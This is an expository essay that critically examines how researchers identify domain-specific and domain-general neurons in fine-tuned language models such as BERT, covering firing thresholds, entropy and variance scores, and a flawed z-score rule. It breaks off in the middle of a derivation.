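# Domain-specific and domain-general neurons in fine-tuned language models, and what they imply for out-of-domain generalisation

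## The claim and the terms it uses

A domain-specific neuron is a unit in a language model that responds strongly to text from one source or subject, such as music reviews, and weakly to text from others. A domain-general neuron responds about equally to text from any source. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Doge Tickets* ("Doge" is short for "domain-general"), reported both kinds in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, after training it to judge product reviews. They suggested that domain-specific neurons partly explain why such models lose accuracy on kinds of text absent from their training, and that a model without the parts responsible would do better on such text. The loss of accuracy is well known, and Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, still describe language models as brittle on data that differ from their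 training data. It is much less clear whether domain-specific neurons contribute to this loss.

### Fine-tuning and domains

BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence follows another, using about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer for a particular task and continue training on labelled examples. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), fine-tuning can change every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model (110 million in the smaller version, BERT-base), not only those in the new layer. The base model is the model before fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters, a neuron that is domain-specific after fine-tuning may already have been domain-specific in the base model.

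For example, Yang and colleagues picked seven categories of Amazon products at random, sampled 6,000 reviews from each, and turned the star ratings into three labels: positive above three stars, neutral at three, and negative below. In one of their three splits, they trained BERT on reviews of beauty products, automotive goods, digital music and gift cards, then tested it on reviews of industrial and scientific supplies, movies and software. The task is still to judge the sentiment of a review, but the subject changes. That change can make the model less accurate, because a word like "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering.

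Each of these categories is a domain. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, formally define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over it, P(X), and a task as a set of labels together with the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X). They acknowledge that researchers use "domain" loosely to mean topic, style, genre or register, and often whatever a given dataset contains. The Penn Treebank, for example, contains reviews and some prose as well as news, though researchers have almost always treated it as a sample of news. A narrower sense is useful for studying neurons, in which a domain is a source or subject of text, such as one product category or one genre, and the task is held fixed. Even then, a domain combines several properties. Reviews of gift cards may be shorter or kinder than reviews of software,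 and a neuron could respond to either difference rather than to the subject.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the aim that concerns Yang and colleagues. The aim is to use several training domains with different distributions to find a function $h$ that minimises the expected error $\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)]$ on a new domain, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. No example from the new domain may be used in training, and out-of-domain generalisation is performance under this condition. Domain adaptation allows such examples. A developer who uses software reviews, with or without star ratings, to prepare a model for software is doing adaptation, and success would show little about how the model handles a subject it was not prepared for. "Unseen" refers only to fine-tuning, since BERT's pretraining data may well have included text about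 software.

Some failure on unseen domains is to be expected whatever the neurons do. Wang and colleagues set out a bound, due to Ben-David and colleagues, for a classifier with two possible labels:

$$\epsilon_{\text{unseen}} \le \epsilon_{\text{training}} + d + \lambda$$

The error on the unseen domain is at most the sum of the error on the training domain, a distance $d$ that measures how well the available classifiers can tell the two domains apart, and $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any one of those classifiers could reach on both. If the same wording calls for opposite labels in the two domains, $\lambda$ is large and none of these classifiers will do well on both. One family of methods tries to shrink $d$ by learning internal representations in which the domains look alike. Preferring domain-general neurons is closely related to that idea, and it has to explain more than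 the distance between the texts already does.

### Neurons, attention heads and the CLS token

BERT-base has 12 layers. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, which every layer revises in two steps. The first step is attention, in which 12 attention heads per layer carry information from one token to another, each head using its own learned weights to settle which tokens matter to which. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Yang and colleagues write it, leaving out minor terms, as

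$$\text{FFN}(z) = W_2 \cdot \text{GELU}(W_1 \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the token's list of 768 numbers. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into 3,072 numbers. The function GELU then leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, and $W_2$ turns the results back into 768 numbers. A neuron is one of the 3,072 intermediate units, so BERT-base, with 12 blocks, has 36,864 neurons.

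The same formula can be written one neuron at a time. Let $w_j$ be neuron $j$'s row of $W_1$ and $v_j$ its column of $W_2$. The neuron's value is $a_j = \text{GELU}(w_j \cdot z)$, and the block's output is the sum of $a_j v_j$ over all neurons. So each neuron detects a pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the output, in proportion to how well the pattern matched.

Other researchers use "neuron" more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any output dimension of any component as a neuron, so one layer of BERT-base has 768 at its output and one attention head has 64. Percentages of "domain-specific neurons" under this definition and under the feed-forward definition therefore have different denominators.

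A neuron has a separate value for every token, so a review of 100 tokens gives 100 values of the same neuron. BERT places a special classification token, CLS, at the front of every input, and for tasks such as sentiment the output layer bases its decision on the final vector, or list of numbers, at that position. Yang and colleagues recorded their neurons there, which gives one value per neuron per review. However, the position is used differently in the base model, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the final CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

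### Activation and attribution

The neuron's activation, $a_j$, measures how strongly the neuron responds. Attribution measures how much the model's output depends on the neuron. A neuron can have high activation but zero attribution. For example, it might respond to every mention of guitars and drums without affecting the sentiment prediction, because the later layers do not use the vector it adds.

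The direct way to measure dependence is to switch the neuron off and see how far the output moves. For BERT-base that means 36,864 extra runs for each input, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contains the standard derivation. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to its output when the neuron has its actual value $a$, and $P(0)$ the probability when the neuron is off. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

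$$P(a) - P(0) \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a}$$

The right-hand side is activation multiplied by gradient, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. If the gradient is zero, the estimate is zero, however large the activation. The approximation is poor where the slope of $P$ changes sharply between 0 and $a$. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that replaces $a$ with the difference between the neuron's values on two contrasting inputs, which makes it well suited to comparing domains.

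Another score is a compromise that needs no gradient. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of the vector it adds, because activation alone doesn't show how much the neuron influences what follows. But a long vector only makes influence possible. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that together produce a behaviour, and found that this product did about as badly as plain activation, while every score that used gradients did far better than either. Which neurons respond to a domain is therefore a poor guide to which neurons the predictions depend on.

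### Four links

With these terms the proposal of Yang and colleagues comes apart into four assertions:

1. After fine-tuning on several domains, some of BERT's neurons are domain-specific.
2. This reflects the high learning variance of over-parameterised models, that is, models with far more parameters than they need to fit their training data.
3. The domain-specific behaviour lowers accuracy on unseen domains.
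4. Removing domain-specific parameters raises that accuracy.

They are not equally confident in all four claims. They report the existence of domain-specific neurons as an observation from a small pilot study. They "suspect" that learning variance shows up inside the model, and say that the domain-specific behaviour "may well cause" the poor results on unseen domains. In their conclusion, they state more firmly that the lower accuracy is a consequence of this behaviour. Each claim needs its own test, since any of them could be true while those next to it are false.

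Learning variance is how much a model's predictions change when its training is repeated. Suppose a team fine-tunes the same model twenty times, each time on a fresh sample of reviews and with a different random order and starting point, and then gives all twenty versions the same new review. The variance is high if their answers differ widely, while agreement on the wrong answer means low variance and high bias. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of a prediction into a part due to the choice of training examples and a part due to the randomness of the training procedure.

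For BERT the second part can be enormous, at least away from the training distribution. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and in the order of the examples. On test data like the training data all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object, where the model must see that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%. (These sentences test syntax, so they are not an unseen domain in the narrow sense of a new subject or source.)

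The evidence that over-parameterisation causes large variance is much weaker. Neal and colleagues trained simple networks with one hidden layer, mostly on images, and found that variance fell as the networks grew wider, even with only 100 training examples. By contrast, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and the three-times-larger BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. These results may not conflict, because BERT-large is deeper as well as wider, and Neal and colleagues did not see the same trend when they varied depth. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a theoretical argument that fine-tuning can overfit noisy data and so produce a large variance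 term. Together, these papers show at most that fine-tuned models can have large variance, not that size alone is enough to produce it.

The variance could also arise before fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, differing only in random seed, on artificial statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each on a new task of the same kind. The models finished pretraining with nearly the same loss, but their accuracy on combinations of cities left out of fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less. This setting is very different from product reviews, but the result suggests that the important differences between models may exist before training on any domain-labelled examples.

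The second link has a further difficulty, because its two terms refer to different things. Learning variance is scatter between training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues' pilot study examined how the activations of one trained model differ between domains. A model could come out the same on every run or differently each time, however many domain-specific neurons it has. To connect the two, someone would have to fine-tune many copies and check whether the copies or architectures with more scatter also have more domain-specific neurons. McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 of their models, whose training data span several genres, so some of the material for this check already exists.

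The claim that domain-specific neurons do harm needs a different test, which compares domain-specificity with accuracy on unseen domains. It is not obvious that greater specificity should go with lower accuracy. A neuron that responds to musical vocabulary may do no harm on software reviews if it stays near zero for them. It does harm if something in those reviews activates it and it then pushes the prediction the wrong way, as a neuron for "unpredictable" might when a model trained on car reviews is tested on film reviews. Testing on one unseen domain is also not enough. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned Meta's OPT 30B on one inference dataset and measured 86.0% accuracy on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. Results from the second dataset alone would have suggested that the model generalises well.

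An improvement after pruning supports the proposal only if removing the same number of other parts helps less, because a smaller model can generalise better for reasons unrelated to domains. In *Doge Tickets*, the pilot study looked at single neurons, but the pruning experiments remove modules, which are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ranked by a gradient-based score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this change and say they believe their findings about neurons also hold for modules. BERT-base has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, and removing one of those blocks removes all 3,072 of its neurons, including the domain-general ones.

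## Counting how often neurons fire in each training domain

The evidence that fine-tuned BERT has domain-specific neurons comes from counting how often individual neurons fire. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues fed the fine-tuned model reviews from three training domains and recorded some of its neurons at the CLS position. For each domain, they counted how many times a neuron's value exceeded minus two. They classed a neuron as domain-specific if its counts were uneven across domains and domain-general if they were similar. The result depends on which reviews the model is given, where in the model the neurons are recorded, and what counts as firing.

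### Choosing and sampling the domains

The domains should share a task and a set of labels. Otherwise a difference in counts may come from the form of the questions rather than their subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They studied six models whose feed-forward blocks are divided into many smaller blocks (experts), with a router that sends each token to only a few of them. For each kind of text, they identified the neurons that contributed most. Two samples of multiple-choice questions with the same kind of content shared 67% of these neurons on average, and two samples of free-text tasks shared 61%. A multiple-choice sample and a free-text sample shared only 35%, even though their content was also of the same kind.

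The Amazon reviews avoid this problem because every category has the same three sentiment labels. Studies that take each domain from a different dataset are more likely to have it. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared five domains in models that answer questions about images, and each question in its driving dataset comes with several images. Some of its "driving" neurons may respond to the number of images.

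The choice of domains to count also matters. Yang and colleagues name digital music, beauty products and gift cards as examples. Only one of their three splits has all three as training domains, and its fourth training domain, automotive goods, seems to be missing from the count. If so, a neuron that fires mainly on reviews of automotive goods would look domain-general.

Raw counts are comparable only if every domain has the same amount of text, measured in reviews for a count at CLS and in tokens for a count over all tokens. Huo and colleagues used nearly the same number of tokens for each domain, about 20 million for one of their models, and ran the texts without padding, so no filler tokens were counted. Yang and colleagues had 5,400 training reviews and 600 development reviews per category, but they don't state how many they used in the pilot study or which portion these came from. Dividing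 each count by the number of inputs gives the activation rate, which adjusts for unequal samples, though rates from small samples are still noisy.

Even when each domain contributes the same number of reviews, the mix of sentiment labels can differ. Suppose 90% of gift-card reviews and 60% of beauty reviews are positive, and a neuron fires on every positive review and no others. Its activation rates are then 90% and 60%. The difference appears to come from the domain, although the neuron responds only to sentiment. Taking the same number of positive, neutral and negative reviews from each domain would prevent this, but Yang and colleagues do not report doing so.

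### Token position and layer

Reading neurons only at the CLS position is best justified in the last feed-forward block. The prediction depends on the CLS vector, and no attention step follows this block, so its values at other positions cannot affect the prediction.

In earlier blocks, neurons that fire at other tokens can still affect CLS through the attention steps that follow. A neuron in the third layer that detects the word "guitar" would fire at that word but perhaps never at CLS, so a count at CLS could miss it. Counting over all tokens would catch it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language-Specific Neurons*, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, mainly in the open models LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. The drawback is that words common to every domain, such as "the", make up much of any text and dilute the differences. Zhou and colleagues found that shared words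 account for some of the overlap between domains, but most of the contrast between domains remained when they looked at those words alone.

CLS also has a drawback: the model assembles its answer at that position, so activations there may reflect the answer more than the subject. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found this problem in chat models, which have no CLS token and answer after the last token of the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the representations at the last token clustered by the letter the model was about to choose rather than by the content of the question. They switched to averaging over all tokens of the question, without the answer choices. The last-block CLS position has a similar role in a sentiment classifier, so its neurons may separate positive reviews from negative ones more sharply than music reviews from beauty-product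 reviews. An unequal mixture of labels would therefore distort the counts most at that position.

Yang and colleagues are not quite consistent about which blocks they recorded. The caption of their main figure refers to the last block, while the text describes a sampled neuron "from each FFN block", and an appendix adds results for different blocks. Recording every block takes little memory, since a running total needs only 36,864 counters per domain. It is also safer, because specific neurons can be spread very unevenly across layers. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Roughly 7,000 were in the second layer, about 100 were in each layer from the fifth to the 47th, and more than 1,000 were in each of the last four. Product categories may not follow the same pattern as languages, but these figures show that recording a single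 layer could be very misleading.

Neurons are best compared within one block, because the general level of firing changes with depth. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran medical articles through eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. The share of active neurons dropped sharply after the first block and then rose gradually. So a neuron that fires on 30% of tokens could be unusually active for one block and ordinary for another.

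### The threshold of minus two

An older activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so a ReLU neuron fires when its output is above zero. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) points out that GELU has no such natural boundary. Yang and colleagues say they count values above minus two because of GELU, but they do not explain how they chose that number.

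The rule cannot apply to the neuron's output. Write $u = w_j \cdot z$ for the input that neuron $j$ passes to GELU. Then

$$\text{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $u$. The lowest value of this function is about −0.17, the figure that *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives as the bottom of its range. Every output is therefore above minus two. Applied to outputs, the rule would count every neuron as active on every review, equal samples would give equal counts, and no neuron could look domain-specific.

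Since Yang and colleagues report unequal counts, they must have applied the rule to something else, almost certainly to the input $u$. They might instead have recorded the 768 numbers that leave the block, which can fall below minus two, but then GELU would not justify the threshold. The version in the NLPCC 2022 proceedings has the same sentence, so it does not settle the question. The code that Yang and colleagues released is worth checking before repeating the study.

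At an input of −2, $\Phi$ is about 0.023 and the output is about −0.05. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes GELU as the average output of a neuron that passes on its input only when the input exceeds a random threshold with a standard normal distribution. An input of −2 then has a 2.3% chance of getting through, and an input of 0 has a 50% chance. A firing cutoff of −2 is therefore generous, because it excludes only neurons that are almost completely shut and counts many whose output is slightly negative. With a cutoff of 0, only neurons with a positive output count.

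The choice also affects what researchers need to save. GELU falls to its minimum at an input of about −0.75 and then rises, so inputs of about −2 and −0.1 both give an output of about −0.05. Researchers who save only the outputs therefore cannot count how often the input was above −2.

Yang and colleagues report counts for only one threshold, but an invented example shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. In it, three neurons have inputs that are normally distributed across the reviews within each domain, with a standard deviation of 1. Each neuron's mean input is exactly one unit higher in domain B than in domain A.

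| Mean input in A and B | Activation rate, threshold −2 | Activation rate, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | 16% and 50% | 0.1% and 2% |
| −1.5 and −0.5 | 69% and 93% | 7% and 31% |
| 0 and 1 | 98% and 99.9% | 50% and 84% |

All three neurons have higher activations in domain B, by the same margin. With the threshold at −2, the first looks clearly domain-specific and the third looks domain-general. With the threshold at 0, the third has the widest gap in firing rate between the domains, and the first barely fires in either. A count of domain-specific neurons therefore means little without the threshold, and it is much more informative if the same neurons stand out at several thresholds.

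Ranking the neurons in a layer by absolute value avoids the need for a fixed threshold. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* counts a neuron as active at a given moment of speech if it is in the top 1% of its layer. The number of active neurons is then the same for every input, so the count can't show whether one domain activates the whole layer more strongly than others do.

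### Gated blocks

Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated feed-forward block. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_j$ and $h_j$, and its value is a product:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot z) \times (h_j \cdot z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The first factor is the gate. Tang and colleagues, Huo and colleagues, and Tanwar and colleagues all count a neuron as active when the output of its activation function, here the gate, is above zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that SiLU is negative for every negative input, so a threshold of zero gives the same count whether it is applied to the function's input or its output. A threshold of −2 would not carry over unchanged from BERT, because SiLU turns an input of −2 into an output of −0.24, about five times the size of the output from BERT's GELU.

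However, a neuron's value is its gate's value multiplied by a second factor. If the second factor is zero, the neuron contributes nothing whatever the gate's value, a point that *ReLU² Wins* (2024) makes in arguing that activity should mean contribution to the output. The above-zero rule can also count a neuron as inactive when its value is large. For example, a gate input of −1.28 gives a gate value of about −0.28, so with a second factor of 10 the neuron's value is −2.8. A neuron with a gate input of 1 and a second factor of 0.5 counts as active, although its value is only 0.37.

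Zhou and colleagues replace the threshold with a measure of total contribution. For a domain $D$ it is

$$I_j(D) = \lVert v_j \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} (p_t\, a_{j,t})^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the domain's tokens, $v_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output, and $p_t$ is the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert for token $t$. In a model without experts, $p_t$ would simply be 1. They then select the neurons with the highest values in each layer. This still requires a decision about how many to select, so they tried four proportions from 1% to 12.5%. In all six models and at all four proportions, two samples from the same domain had more selected neurons in common than samples from different domains. At 1% the overlap was 51–68% within domains and 8–13% between them. The BERT study has no comparable check on its threshold.

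### Counts or mean values

Counting how often a neuron fires ignores how strongly it fires, since a value just over the threshold counts the same as a value of 10. Averaging includes strength but hides frequency. A neuron that reaches 10 on one review in twenty and is zero on the others has the same mean, 0.5, as a neuron with a value of 0.5 on every review, but with a threshold of zero their activation rates are 5% and 100%. Positive and negative values can also cancel in an average, so Armstrong and colleagues average absolute values. They also exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average across all domains, because switching those off harms every domain alike.

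Tang and colleagues compared selecting neurons by activation rate with selecting them by mean activation value in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each method, they selected the 1% of neurons whose values were most unevenly distributed over languages, set them to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. The neurons chosen by activation rate mainly affected their own language, while those chosen by mean value also affected other languages. For example, switching off the "Indonesian" neurons chosen by mean value made the model worse at Spanish. This result favours counts, but it is a single comparison, and languages differ in far more of their vocabulary than product categories do.

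### What the pilot study found

Yang and colleagues report both domain-specific and domain-general neurons in their main figure, which plots firing counts for a random sample of neurons. In the appendix they plot the first 35 neurons of each block shown, and again report both kinds. The first 35 are a fair choice because the order of neurons within a block has no meaning, and a fixed rule prevents anyone from picking the most striking cases. But 35 is only about 1% of a block's 3,072 neurons, and the published version omits the appendix.

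These figures are reasonable evidence that some neurons in fine-tuned BERT fire at different rates on different product categories. They do not support the introduction's stronger claim that "a large portion of parameters are domain-specific". Neither version gives a proportion, and in their conference slides Yang and colleagues repeat the abstract's phrase "a critical portion" without a number. They report no counts from the base model for comparison, and no significance test to show which differences are larger than those expected between two random samples of reviews from the same category. More fundamentally, they never state how unequal a neuron's counts must be to make it domain-specific, so even a reader with all 36,864 sets of counts could not work out what proportion they meant.

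## Scoring how specific a neuron is to one domain

To define a domain-specific neuron, researchers need a score that condenses the neuron's activation rates across domains into one number, and a cutoff on that score. They use several scores, and a neuron can be highly specific by one and not specific at all by another. The table gives two of these scores for three invented neurons and four domains.

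| Neuron | Activation rates in the four domains | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.135 |
| C | 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.000075 |

Neuron A is domain-general and neuron B is domain-specific on any sensible definition, while neuron C hardly fires. Low entropy and high variance should both indicate specificity, but they give conflicting results for C. It has the lowest entropy of the three, so by entropy it is the most specific, but its variance is close to zero, so by variance it is nearly as general as A.

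### Variance of activation rates

Let $p_{j,d}$ be the activation rate of neuron $j$ in domain $d$, and $\bar{p}_j$ its average over the $k$ domains. The variance is

$$V_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d}(p_{j,d}-\bar{p}_j)^2$$

This score is high when a neuron's firing rates differ by many percentage points. If the neuron fires at the same rate in three of four domains and its rate in the fourth differs by $\delta$, the variance is $3\delta^2/16$, whatever the shared rate is. B has a gap of 0.85, while C has a gap of only 0.02.

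A low variance shows only that the rates are close together. A neuron that never fires has a variance of zero, just like A, so anyone who uses low variance to find domain-general neurons also needs to set a minimum activation rate.

A high variance is ambiguous too. A neuron that fires on 5% of music reviews and 90% of reviews in each other domain has the same variance as B, although it responds to three of the four domains. A neuron with rates of 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a variance of 0.181, so this score ranks a neuron that responds to two domains above one that responds to a single domain. Sampling error also adds to the variance. If a neuron's true rate is 0.5 in every domain and each domain has 500 reviews, the expected variance from chance alone is about 0.0004, five times C's.

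### Entropy of normalised rates

Tang and colleagues devised an entropy score for languages and called it Language Activation Probability Entropy, or LAPE. They divide each of a neuron's rates by the sum of its rates, which turns them into shares, and take the entropy of the shares:

$$p'_{j,d} = \frac{p_{j,d}}{\sum_{c} p_{j,c}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_{d} p'_{j,d}\log_2 p'_{j,d}$$

B's rates add up to 1.05, so its shares are 0.857 for the first domain and 0.048 for each of the others, and its entropy is 0.82 bits. Entropy is zero when a neuron fires in only one domain and reaches its maximum, 2 bits for four domains, when all the rates are equal. Unlike variance, entropy distinguishes a neuron that fires only on music from one that fires on everything except music. The neuron with a rate of 0.05 on music and 0.90 on each of the others scores 1.69 bits.

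Dividing by the sum removes all information about how often the neuron fires, so rates of 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 give the same entropy as rates of 1, 0, 0 and 0. This is a serious problem in small samples, where a few firings can all occur in one domain by chance. If each domain has 100 reviews, a rate of 0.02 means the neuron fired twice. A general neuron that fired on two of the 400 reviews would have about a one-in-four chance of firing both times in the same domain and scoring zero. A neuron that fired only once always scores zero. In a model the size of BERT-base, a ranking by entropy alone could place many such neurons among the most domain-specific.

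Tang and colleagues avoid this by requiring a neuron to fire often in at least one language. Their minimum is the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. B would pass this filter, but C would not. They say they took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and then applied the minimum, but they ended up with about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons, which is the full 1%. This suggests they applied the minimum first, because otherwise it would have removed some of the 1%.

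Such a high minimum also removes some specific neurons. A neuron that detects the word "vinyl" might fire on 5% of music reviews and on nothing else. Requiring a minimum number of firings instead would guard against chance results while removing fewer specific neurons. With four domains of equal size, if a general neuron fires on ten reviews, the chance that all ten come from the same domain is only about 1 in 260,000. The percentile rule may also fail with Yang and colleagues' firing cutoff of −2, because more than 5% of the rates might then equal 1. The 95th percentile would then be 1, and no neuron could exceed it.

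Entropy also undervalues differences between high firing rates. A neuron that fires on every music review and on half of the reviews in each other domain has a gap of 50 percentage points, but its entropy is 1.92 bits out of a maximum of 2. The variance of its firing rates, 0.047, better indicates that its behaviour depends on the domain.

A neuron with low entropy can also belong to more than one domain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific if its entropy is low enough. The neurons that Tang and colleagues identified in the largest LLaMA-2 belonged to 1.5 languages each on average, and roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies a stricter test that requires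 a neuron to have a dominant language as well as low entropy.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object that the score depends on which languages are compared. The same is true of domains, so a neuron is only specific to a domain relative to the other domains measured. Suppose B's first domain is music, and B also fires on 90% of film reviews. Its entropy is 0.82 bits out of a possible 2 when films are left out and 1.44 bits out of a possible 2.32 when they are included, which makes B look like a neuron for entertainment rather than music.

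They also object that counting only positive values ignores any information in the negative ones. They propose replacing the zero threshold with a percentile of the neuron's activations and counting how often the neuron exceeds it. In their formula, this is the 90th percentile of the same neuron's values in the same language. About a tenth of any set of values lies above its 90th percentile, so the score is about 0.1 for every neuron in every language. Their description in words mentions the "overall activation distribution", and a percentile taken over several neurons or languages together would avoid this problem. They found that their method and LAPE selected largely different neurons, but an almost arbitrary ranking would also have differed from LAPE's.

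### Entropy applied to domains

Huo and colleagues applied the entropy score to five domains of images: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes and remote sensing (images taken from above, for instance by satellite). They scored each part of the model separately, selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assigned a neuron to a domain if its activation rate in that domain exceeded a set threshold.

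The printed formula for the entropy uses the raw rates instead of the shares. This is presumably a slip, because the step before it defines the shares so that an entropy can be computed. Code that follows the printed formula will give very different results. For example, a neuron that fires on every token in all five domains would score zero and look perfectly specific.

Huo and colleagues studied two models. In the language-model part of one, LLaVA-NeXT, they assigned 2,120 neurons to remote sensing, 1,536 to driving, 915 to medicine, 683 to everyday scenes and 423 to documents. They suggest that a model has more neurons specific to a domain when the domain was less common in its training data and is harder for it to process. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. They offer a similar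 explanation, as the model was trained mostly on English. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the training data.

These numbers also don't measure how common domain-specific neurons are. Selecting the lowest 1% gives 1% in any model, even one in which every neuron is almost perfectly general. Huo and colleagues' report that fewer than 1% of neurons are domain-specific therefore reflects their selection rule. Testing Yang and colleagues' claim about "a large portion of parameters" would require a cutoff fixed in advance, such as an entropy below 1 bit and a minimum rate, so that the proportion could be 1% or 40%.

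### Standardised differences between means

A standardised mean difference uses the neuron's values directly, so it needs no cutoff for firing:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{m_{j,1}-m_{j,2}}{s_j}$$

Here $m_{j,1}$ and $m_{j,2}$ are the neuron's mean values in two domains and $s_j$ is its standard deviation over inputs. The score is high when the gap between the means is large compared with the neuron's ordinary variation. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation within a domain, the three neurons in the earlier threshold example all have a standardised difference of exactly 1, although their activation rates suggested very different degrees of specificity.

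The score is misleading when the variation is tiny. A gap of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a score of 2, but a difference that small is unlikely to affect anything later in the model. So this score, too, may need a filter on the size of the values.

With more than two domains, we can compare each domain's mean with the mean over all domains, which gives one z-score per domain. If we count firing as 1 and not firing as 0, and use the standard deviation over all inputs, B scores 1.45 in its own domain and −0.48 in each of the others. C scores 0.21 and −0.07 respectively. By this measure, C is mildly specific, which is a fairer description than entropy or variance gives.

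### The definition of domain-invariant neurons in DIN-Retrieval

*Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses z-scores for the opposite purpose, to find "domain-invariant neurons" (DINs). Its method, DIN-Retrieval, picks solved problems from a source domain to include in the prompt for a question from a target domain. For example, it might pick school maths problems to help with a formal logic question, so the task changes along with the domain. The neurons here are dimensions of the hidden state (the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next), averaged over the input's tokens.

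For one such dimension, let $m_S$ and $m_T$ be its mean values in the source and target domains, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be its mean and standard deviation over the inputs of both domains pooled together. Yan and colleagues define

$$z_S = \frac{m_S-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z_T = \frac{m_T-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A dimension counts as invariant if its z-scores $z_S$ and $z_T$ are both above a threshold $\tau$ or both below $-\tau$. If too many dimensions qualify, only those with the largest $|z_S|+|z_T|$ are kept.

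The trouble is that the pooled mean always lies between the two domain means. If $w$ is the proportion of the pooled inputs that come from the source domain, then $\mu = w\,m_S + (1-w)\,m_T$. Substituting this into the definitions gives

$$z_S = \frac{(1-w)(m_S-m_T)}{\sigma}, \qquad z_T = -\frac{w\,(m_S-m_T)}{\sigma}$$

Since $w$ is between 0 and 1, the two z-scores have opposite signs whenever the means differ. For example, with equal sample sizes, a source mean of 3 and a target mean of 1 give a pooled mean of 2, so the source mean is above it and the target mean is below. If the means are equal, both z-scores are zero. The printed rule therefore selects no dimensions for any non-negative $\tau$, not even those with identical means in both domains, which are the strongest candidates for being called invariant.

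The rule for choosing among qualifying dimensions has a related flaw. Adding the sizes of the two z-scores gives

$$|z_S|+|z_T| = \frac{|m_S-m_T|}{\sigma}$$

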